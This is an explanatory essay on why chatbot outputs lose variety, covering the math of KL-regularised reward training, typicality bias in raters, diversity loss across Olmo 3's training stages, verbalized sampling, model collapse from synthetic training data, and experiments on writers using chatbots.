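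Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

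π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they get the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same number and the split stays at 0.6 and 0.4. At this optimum, reward training removes bad answers but doesn't change the ratio between equally good ones.

But a small difference in reward can greatly change how often a chatbot gives an answer. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and 60 per cent of raters prefer one. Under the standard model of such comparisons, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds of the preferred answer become 1.5 to the power of 10, about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives it 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred the other.

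*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of optimum leaves some probability on every answer that had some before, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. This is true only in the strict sense that no possible answer's probability falls to zero. With β at 0.05, the less popular answer in the example would appear about once in 3,300 attempts.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a less reassuring explanation, in which maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few answers and the penalty only counteracts this. Without the penalty, a model that always gives the same one of two equally good answers gets the same average reward as a model that alternates between them, so maximising average reward does not stop a model from dropping the second answer.

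### Raters who prefer the familiar

Ties may also be rarer than they look, because raters may favour the more familiar of two equally good answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and consider it a basic cause of mode collapse. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

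To add the bias to the formula, Zhang and colleagues use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. The reward becomes the answer's true quality plus α log π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias. For answers of equal quality, the optimum is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α/β is 2, the exponent is 3. Cubing the two answers' probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to about 0.77 and 0.23. The effect is larger with more answers. If one metaphor for time has a probability of 0.19 and nine others have 0.09 each, cubing and rescaling raises the first metaphor's probability to about 0.51, although no rater thinks it is better than the rest.

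An exponent of 3 sharpens probabilities as much as a temperature of one-third would, but here it applies to whole answers. Users can't simply reverse this by raising the temperature, because temperature acts on every token and raising it would also bring back the nonsense that post-training removed.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. An increase of one standard deviation in the probability gap raised that answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42 to 47 per cent, depending on the base model. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, confirm the direction of the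 effect. They don't show how strongly it sharpens a chatbot's probabilities, because the researchers fitted them to averages per token and the formula uses whole answers.

The test matched answers for correctness but not for clarity. A clear answer may be easier to predict and more helpful, in which case raters would be right to prefer it. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, across four collections of rated answers, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because good answers may be more probable than bad ones, and GPT-4, not people, rated one of the collections.

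### Base models and their chatbot versions

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the 2023 paper found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across texts. It found no meaningful difference in variety when models followed general instructions, so the effect depended on the task.

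*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used tasks that reward unpredictability to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four chatbots built from it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's own chatbot answered "7" most of the time. The base model's answers were spread much more evenly, but 7 was still the most common, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. People also overuse 7 when they try to be random.

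The models also played rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places. Their opponent was a program that had access to their probabilities and played against their most likely move. The scores below are for models with 70 billion parameters and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
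| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Chatbot trained on examples only | −21 | 6 |
| The same, with training on preferences and rewards | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's chatbot | −50 | −38 |

Training on examples made the chatbots' answers more predictable, and the later stages of training increased the effect. In games, the chatbots also became more predictable after a win or a draw than after a loss, as people often do.

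To test creativity, West and Potts had people compare four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the most original poem on every subject, and a chatbot always wrote the most pleasant. One of the base model's poems about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a chatbot's begins "Rich aroma fills the air". The raters' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Typicality bias would produce ratings like these, and training a model on them would not reward originality. But the test was small, with only 15 poems on each subject.

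### Where the variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety during the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every stage. They generated 16 answers per request for 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers to each request differed in meaning on average. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. For a third version, RL-Zero, the developers skipped the examples and preferences and trained the base model only on rewards. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

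| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both chatbots, the largest loss came from imitating examples, before raters' preferences played any direct part, so the formula for reward training can't explain it. Khoriaty and colleagues also found a loss at the imitation stage in the earlier OLMo-2-7B.

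The training examples are the most likely reason for the lost variety. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million of them, but just two other chatbots had written the answers, and a model trained that way will presumably write like those two however many examples it sees. The developers then trained this narrowed model further on answers from several sources to make the Instruct model, which regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. The new examples also differed in other ways, and any retraining might have restored some variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more sources.

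Typicality bias could still have contributed indirectly. The models that wrote the examples had also been post-trained, so their answers could pass on the preferences of earlier raters. Training on model-written answers could also help explain why chatbots from different companies resemble one another, if their developers use answers from the same few models.

RL-Zero shows that training with rewards need not destroy variety. It was rewarded mostly for things a program can check, such as correct sums and working code, and was trained without a KL penalty. But it was a much worse assistant, and its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

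A model that solves more problems gives less varied answers because it makes fewer different mistakes. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions about format, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained, so most of it was real. On maths, 57 to 64 per cent remained, and on two programming tests, 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent. People who call the loss harmful and people who call it quality control can therefore both be right, but about different tasks.

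Stories can't be checked in this way, and the trade-off was sharpest for them. By the Vendi score, sixteen stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from either chatbot were only as varied as about 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the chatbots' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. It may favour the kind of writing other chatbots produce, but a margin that large suggests that many of the base model's stories were poor, and incoherent text can look varied. The Think model's stories became far more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Their score for different word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

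Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think model skip its written reasoning. It then got more answers wrong, but its answers were no more varied, except for stories, which varied slightly more.

### Sameness in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West argued in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (August 2026) that post-training mostly reveals a sameness that base models already have. They tested four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families on the 100 requests from the study by Jiang and colleagues. For most requests, a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after training on examples, and the later stages raised it only a little. Nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers at every stage. This part of the study left out base models, which don't reliably answer requests, so it can't show how similar the answers were before post-training.

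To find out, the researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model's answers still clearly favoured particular metaphors for every topic except hope. Those preferences could not have come from the new examples, so they must have come from the model's earlier training on prediction.

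They then added one new metaphor per topic. If it used the model's most common image, such as a river for time, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of later answers. The sixth most common image reached only 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich", from a single example, and kept writing about rivers. It did adopt the food metaphor for time when that was repeated five to seven times, and a company that trains on millions of examples could easily repeat an idea that often. Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that examples can amplify sameness but not introduce it is therefore too strong.

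Changing the prompt narrowed base models' answers without any further training. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, Llama chose a river 87 per cent of the time. Olmo 3 chose a thief in 85 per cent of its answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76 per cent. Putting three famous metaphors before the opening also narrowed the answers.

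West and Potts found that base models gave varied answers, as did Karouzos and colleagues, while Fortier and colleagues found them uniform (Peter West worked on both the first study and the last). The results are compatible if a base model's probabilities are a mixture. A line about time could come from a poem, a joke, a school exercise or a chatbot's reply, and the probabilities reflect all of them. Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent probability to the line being a chatbot's reply, and writes about a river 87 per cent of the time in that case and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. Overall, it would write about a river in 27 per cent of its answers. If post-training only made the model treat every line as a chatbot's reply, the figure would rise to 87 per cent. The base model would be more varied than the chatbot, as the comparisons found, but the chatbot's habit would still have come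 from the base model.

This explanation doesn't account for how base models learned the habit. The Web now contains many chatbot replies, and some developers add question-and-answer text before post-training begins. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers did this; the model needed less prompting to converge. Prompting a base model with "Sure! Happy to help." may therefore make it imitate older chatbots, so the sameness would partly come from earlier post-training. Imitation is a weaker explanation for the effect of the famous metaphors, which don't sound like a chatbot, but they do cue the model to produce more famous metaphors. When the researchers used metaphors about nature instead, the answers shifted towards mist, seeds and fog.

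In a preliminary check, how often an image such as the river appeared in the training text did not by itself predict whether the models converged on it. The most common image also sometimes changed between the base model and the chatbot, so post-training must do more than strengthen the base model's existing tendencies. This evidence comes from metaphors on five topics, where stock answers are readily available. Overall, post-training appears to account for most of the measured drop in variety, though the answer the chatbots converge on often comes from the base model.

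### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues asked chatbots for five answers together with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a request for one joke about coffee has a particular joke as its most likely answer, while the most likely answer to a request for a whole distribution is a set of different jokes. The table gives the average distance in meaning, multiplied by 100, over 30 answers to each request.

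| Task | One answer at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters agreed that the answers with probabilities were the most varied. On a scale from 1 to 4, pairs of stories scored 2.74 for variety when the chatbot wrote them one at a time, 2.76 when it wrote them as a list, and 3.06 when it gave each one a probability.

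Much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities with that request and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. The probabilities may help more in producing a realistic distribution than a complete list. When GPT-4.1 was asked to name a US state, its answers more closely matched how often each state appears on the Web if it stated probabilities, whereas a list gave every state equal weight.

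The method takes more time and computation and can lower quality. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that quality fell somewhat whether models were asked for a plain list of answers or a list with probabilities, though it fell less in larger models. Asking for more answers at once increased variety but lowered quality. When larger models reasoned step by step first, quality rose. Another chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality. Safety hardly changed: the models refused 97.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 98.2 per cent before.

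### Changing the training

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) both propose reinforcement learning that aims for both variety and quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* suggests dividing each reward by the probability of the answer. If two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and each has a reward of 1, their adjusted rewards are 1.67 and 2.5. The rarer answer gets a larger reward whenever it appears, which pushes the two probabilities back towards equality. A rare bad answer can also get a larger reward, so the method relies on rewards that reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

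Karouzos and colleagues expect broader training examples to slow the loss of variety but not prevent it, because their two chatbots lost variety at different stages yet ended up at about the same level. They suggest also changing the training algorithm, for instance by reversing the KL penalty so that it penalizes a model for dropping answers, as training on prediction does.

Further training on people's answers has come closest to matching human variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same question are the same, which they call a collision. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of a collision is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. At 0.77 and 0.23, it rises to about 0.65. Dividing a model's collision rate by the human rate gives 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's, and more than 1 when they are less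 varied.

They tested four small chatbots from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the four had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After enough training on people's survey answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started with too much variety and others with too little, with ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64, and training brought them closer to the human level.

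Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's, and C is the chance of a collision, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The quantity under the root is the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts human answers than a perfect model would. If the excess loss is 0.01, the two collision rates can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that predicts a group's answers almost perfectly must be about as varied as the group. This guarantee is useful for a survey question but much less useful for an essay, because the loss adds up over the tokens. An excess of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens. The bound is then the root of 5, about 2.2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

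Training a model to match people's answers on one task can make it worse at others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a chatbot with one billion parameters on American opinion polls. On questions it had not seen, its average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17, because temperature can't change which answer the model is most likely to give. Jo also trained the model on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said. It became somewhat better at the game but lost its ability to write creatively.

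### Consequences for the two critiques

In *Verbalized Sampling*, a base model with 70 billion parameters had a variety score of 22.5 per cent. Its chatbot version scored 5.3 per cent after training on preferences, but asking for probabilities raised that to about 15 per cent, two-thirds of the base model's score. Rewording a request could not bring back alternatives that compression had erased, so much of the variety was still in the model. This counts against the blurry JPEG as an explanation of why chatbots repeat themselves, though the base model may well have already lost rare views or facts from the Web.

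Fine-tuning adds new text, so its success is weaker evidence about what a model had kept. It is stronger evidence about the "stochastic parrot" critique. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models with ordinary prediction training, and the models' survey answers became about as varied as people's. The models still chose words by probability and presumably had no more intention to communicate than before. So neither the reliance on probabilities nor the lack of intent can explain why their earlier answers were too uniform.

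The "stochastic parrot" paper's warning that a large collection of text isn't necessarily diverse has held up better than its other claims. Bender and colleagues were writing about the Web, but the warning applies at least as well to post-training. Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its variety through training on 2.3 million examples from two sources.

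## Whether chatbot text makes other writing more uniform

Chatbots learn from the Web, and people now publish a lot of chatbot text there. Chiang warned in 2023 that the more of it they publish, the more the Web becomes "a blurrier version of itself". He was thinking of content mills, companies that reword existing material and make the original harder to find.

The Web could become blurrier in two ways. New models could learn from the output of older ones and lose something each time, like photocopies of photocopies. People could also write more alike because they use the same chatbots, even if no model trained on another model's text.

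### How a rare phrase disappears

Researchers call the first possibility model collapse. Suppose that one of 1,000 weather reports mentions a "mackerel sky". A very simple model learns how often each phrase occurs and writes 1,000 new reports with the same probabilities. Each new report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the phrase, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

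If none of the new reports contains the phrase, a second model trained only on those reports gives it a probability of zero, and so does every model after it. If the phrase does appear in the first round of reports, it can still disappear in a later round.

| Rounds | Chance that the phrase is gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

A phrase that occurs in 100 of the original reports is practically certain to survive all ten rounds.

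The copying has no bias against rare phrases. In most runs of the whole process, the mackerel sky is gone within two rounds, but it tends to become more common in the runs where it survives, so its average share across many runs stays at 1 in 1,000. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such averages are a poor guide, since developers can't afford to repeat the training many times and care about what happens in a single run.

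In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed that a process like this must eventually end with a single phrase repeated for ever. They distinguish early collapse, in which models lose rare material, from late collapse, in which the output has little in common with the original data. The main cause is bad luck in sampling, but a model can also be too simple for its data. For example, a program that could only describe film scores with a bell curve would centre it on 5 even if half the critics gave 0 and half gave 10. Imperfect training adds errors too.

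The researchers also tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next version on the continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first version wrote about church architecture. Nine rounds later, the model responded to the same passage by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round's training data, performance fell only slightly.

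This experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so produces repetitive text even without retraining. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to check whether it was to blame, and the later versions became even worse. But a penalty on repetition doesn't bring back the unlikely phrases that beam search leaves out.

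Actual language models also differ from the weather example because they give some probability to phrases they have never seen, so a lost phrase could return by chance. Top-p sampling makes this less likely because it excludes the lowest-probability tokens in every round.

### Keeping the original text

Most of the early experiments discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, considered this unrealistic because old text stays on the Web when new text arrives. If every weather model trains on the original reports as well as all the later ones, the report about the mackerel sky stays in the training text, though the phrase may become rarer.

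Researchers trained series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training collection, the next model predicted the test stories less well. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. More data alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections without any of the original stories still got worse, though more slowly.

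Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained this with a series of linear models, the kind that fit a straight line to data. Count the first model's error as 1 unit. If new data replace the old, each round adds another unit, so the error after 100 rounds is 100. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the total in round *i* and adds at most 1/*i*² to the error. The total can never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

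In the intermediate case, where the synthetic data grow but the original data are gone, round *i* adds 1/*i* to the error, which reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps growing slowly.

Rare features can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. In the same paper, models that generate pictures of faces kept large differences such as gender when data accumulated, but stopped producing details such as glasses. The experiment with stories was also a mild test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original dataset, TinyStories, at a kindergarten reading level, so it presumably had few unusual phrases to lose.

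### Eight meanings of "collapse"

By 2025 the argument was partly about what "model collapse" meant. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one study, the error of an image generator doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

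Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2024 reply, consider a catastrophic decline unlikely if original text stays in the training data. They do expect models to lose rare material, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They also calculated that, in a process like the weather example, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. With as much text as the Web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun.

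That figure is less reassuring about rare phrases. A phrase that occurs in only one report has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first round, whether the collection holds a thousand reports or a million. A larger collection protects phrases that occur many times in it, but there will always be others that occur only once.

Theorists still disagree about whether mixing original and synthetic data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and a result that collapse persists even when developers mix the two kinds of data. The answer also depends on the definition of collapse. Under one definition listed in *Context Collapse* (2026), collapse occurs if synthetic data change how a model's performance depends on the amount of training data, which could happen while the model is still improving.

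*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. On its account, whether a model collapses depends on whether errors can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of data. A model can therefore train entirely on another model's text without collapsing, as long as that model learned only from stable sources.

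That is hard to establish for text from the Web. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies already have large collections from before chatbots were common. Those collections will preserve older phrases such as "mackerel sky", but they can't supply phrases that people have coined since.

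### Chiang's test

Chiang proposed a test of his analogy. If a company won't use its model's text to train the next model, he wrote, that suggests the text isn't good enough for readers either. He predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep chatbot text out of the training data for GPT-4. OpenAI never published enough about those data for outsiders to check. Chiang added that once models produce output as good as their input, the analogy with lossy compression "will no longer be applicable", though he suspected this would take a major breakthrough.

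Developers now train models on enormous quantities of model-written text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls such text a standard component of training. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the company DatologyAI generated over eight trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model that anyone can download. The full training mix had 20 trillion tokens, so up to 40 per cent of it could be synthetic. Most of the synthetic text consists of rewritten Web pages. DatologyAI selected high-quality pages, then had a model rewrite them, for instance as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher.

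The chip company Nvidia does the same, and its data are widely used. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia had a model from Alibaba rewrite Web pages in five ways, which yielded 2.1 trillion new tokens, and it left the lowest-quality pages out of training. About 70 per cent of the training text for another company's model, *Motif 3* (2026), comes from Nvidia's published collections, which contain both original and synthetic text. One model's style could therefore spread to several others, although nobody has shown that this is why chatbots resemble one another.

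Most developers mix synthetic text with original text, but *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe.

Models trained on rewritten pages can do better than models trained on the originals. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions about general knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths. They used a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to rewrite the text.

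| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The source pages alone | 11.8 |
| The best existing collection of Web pages | 13.8 |
| Source pages plus a Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.1 |
| Source pages plus tutorials | 14.3 |
| Source pages plus lists of questions and answers | 14.5 |
| Source pages plus tables | 14.8 |
| Source pages plus maths problems | 15.3 |

Training on even the plain paraphrase gave better results than training on the source pages alone, though it didn't beat the best Web collection. A rewriting model 27 times larger did no better, so the benefit seems to come mostly from the new format rather than from the rewriting model's extra knowledge. The tests favour this kind of text, since training on many questions and answers prepares a model for them. They don't measure whether the model's prose is varied.

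For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta and measured how well they predicted ordinary text. Training on rewritten Web pages alone worked no better than training on the originals. But when there was plenty of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than original text alone.

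The researchers also had a model write textbook chapters on topics taken from Web pages, without giving it the pages to rewrite. Models trained only on these chapters did clearly worse on many kinds of text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbook text eventually did better than those trained on Web pages alone, but models trained on a mixture with two-thirds did not. Kang and colleagues say the textbook results show patterns that theories of model collapse predict, whereas training on rewritten pages caused no decline. But they looked at only one round of training on synthetic text, and a loss too small to notice in one round could add up over many.

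Models met Chiang's first criterion, a company's willingness to use the text, some time ago. His second, that the output be as good as the input, is harder to apply because a model that rewrites a page works from the original rather than from memory, whereas Chiang was thinking of copies of copies. The textbook chapters are closer to what he had in mind, and they did worse.

Selection can also make a collection better than the model's typical output. If a model solves one maths problem in ten and a program discards the wrong solutions, the next model trains only on correct ones. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia kept translations into Indian languages only if they passed a quality check, and people reviewed samples to improve the checks. Such filters add information that the model's own output doesn't contain, whereas saving a JPEG repeatedly adds none.

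Developers also use specialised synthetic text to fill gaps in training data. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports that adding synthetic legal text to a smaller model's training raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Model output can therefore be better training material than the average Web page for many purposes, which counts against a simple version of the blurry JPEG critique.

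But Chiang's test measures only quality, and text can be good for training and still lack variety. Olmo 3's Think model, which learned from other chatbots' answers, was good at maths, but its output had lost most of its variety. Filtering for quality may also reduce variety if it removes unusual text along with bad text. Model output therefore largely passes Chiang's test for usefulness, but it has not passed an equivalent test for variety.

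### People who write with a chatbot

The second route doesn't depend on any of this. If thousands of people accept suggestions from the same model, their texts could become more alike within a day.

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He paid 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay without help, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Some writers did more than one session. When using a model, they could press a key to get five suggested continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject all the suggestions. They accepted one about 70 per cent of the time, and each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays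 it was used for.

| Measure | No model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the essays' main points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Different main points, as a share of all | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Different five-word sequences, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than essays written without a model, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. Padmakumar and He traced the difference to InstructGPT's suggestions, which varied less than GPT-3's. The parts that people wrote themselves did not become more alike. Stringing words together according to probabilities, as GPT-3 does, did not make the essays noticeably more uniform until developers also trained the model to please people. Both models are long out of date, but the result agrees with later research on the stage of training at which models lose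 variety.

The effect was also small. The similarity score rose by 8 per cent, which a reader comparing two of the essays would hardly have noticed.

Readers may even prefer the more uniform texts. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked nearly 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote without help, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some for up to five. Other people judged the stories without knowing which group they came from. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most. But the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were more similar to one another than the unaided ones.

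Both results can hold because novelty is judged one story at a time, while diversity depends on how much the stories differ from each other. Suppose 100 writers each have a different plot that readers would give 5 out of 10, and a chatbot offers each of them one of ten plots that readers would give 6. If they all accept, each writer has a better plot, but the group has ten plots instead of 100. A judge who reads only a few of the stories will mostly see the improvement. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

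*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes the same pattern in a brainstorming experiment by Anderson and colleagues. People who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT had suggested similar ones to everyone.

Writing can also become more uniform when one group moves towards another. In the Cornell experiment from which Chayka took the essay about biryani, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some received suggestions from a language model as they typed. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indian participants towards American ways of writing. A single diversity score would show the loss of variety but not which group's writing had changed more. The suggestions also saved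 the Americans more effort, because the Indian participants had to correct more of what they accepted.

### What a rewrite makes uniform

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, from March 2026, measures several aspects of an essay separately. The researchers took 1,375 essays by American students on car-free cities or the electoral college and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one in three ways. It was asked simply to improve the essay, to strengthen the argument with objections and replies, or to rewrite the essay freely. A second model, GPT-5, scored the essays on several scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the variance of those scores, meaning how widely they spread around their average, changed after rewriting.

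| Aspect of the essay | Improve it | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite it freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between ideas | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The largest fall in variation is also the easiest to defend, because it left fewer incoherent essays. When GPT-5-mini simply improved the essays, the average score for connections rose from 2.1 to 4.1 in the weakest third and from 3.5 to 4.1 in the strongest third.

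Originality of structure is different, because the essays that had the most of it lost some. The 34 essays with the most unusual structures fell from an average score of 2.9 to 2.1, while the most conventional ones rose from 1.0 to 1.7. Groups selected for extreme scores normally move somewhat towards the middle, but that can't account for the whole change, because the overall variance shrank too.

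The same model made the essays more alike in depth of argument when asked to improve them and less alike when asked to strengthen the argument. The researchers conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not an intrinsic property of it. The result for connections between ideas doesn't fit this conclusion well, since all three requests reduced the variance in those connections by at least two-thirds.

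No students took part in the rewriting, so the results show what would happen if every student pasted in an essay and handed in whatever came back. The writers in Padmakumar and He's experiment kept control of about two-thirds of their text, and their essays changed much less. The scores also came from a model closely related to the one that did the rewriting. If GPT-5 gives a 4 to the kind of organisation that GPT-5-mini tends to produce, the scores will bunch together more than human readers' scores might. Two essays can also receive the same score for their connections without sharing any ideas.

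### Published writing

Outside experiments, researchers can more easily show that people use chatbots than that their writing has become more uniform. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a language model's help in most biomedical papers from December 2025. Peter and colleagues cite similar research on journalism and Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia study, Brooks and colleagues (2024) set AI detectors so that they wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged more than 5 per cent of new English articles. Many of the flagged articles promoted the writer's own interests or took a side in a controversy, so they were not bland in the sense of lacking a point of view.

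If an experimenter decides at random who gets a chatbot, any difference between the groups' writing is probably due to the chatbot. Outside experiments, authors decide for themselves whether to use one. Scientists who aren't fluent in English, for example, may be more likely to use a chatbot, and their papers may have differed from other people's to begin with. Comparing papers from 2021 with papers from 2025 doesn't solve this problem, because subjects, journals and authors also change over four years. If chatbots help more people publish, the literature could gain new kinds of authors and topics while individual sentences become more alike.

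Editors made a newspaper's articles similar by applying a house style long before chatbots, so a model may only be replacing one source of uniformity with another. People also pick up words from what they read. An author who writes "delve" without a chatbot's help may have learned the word from chatbot text, and a detector of AI writing can't distinguish this influence from direct use.

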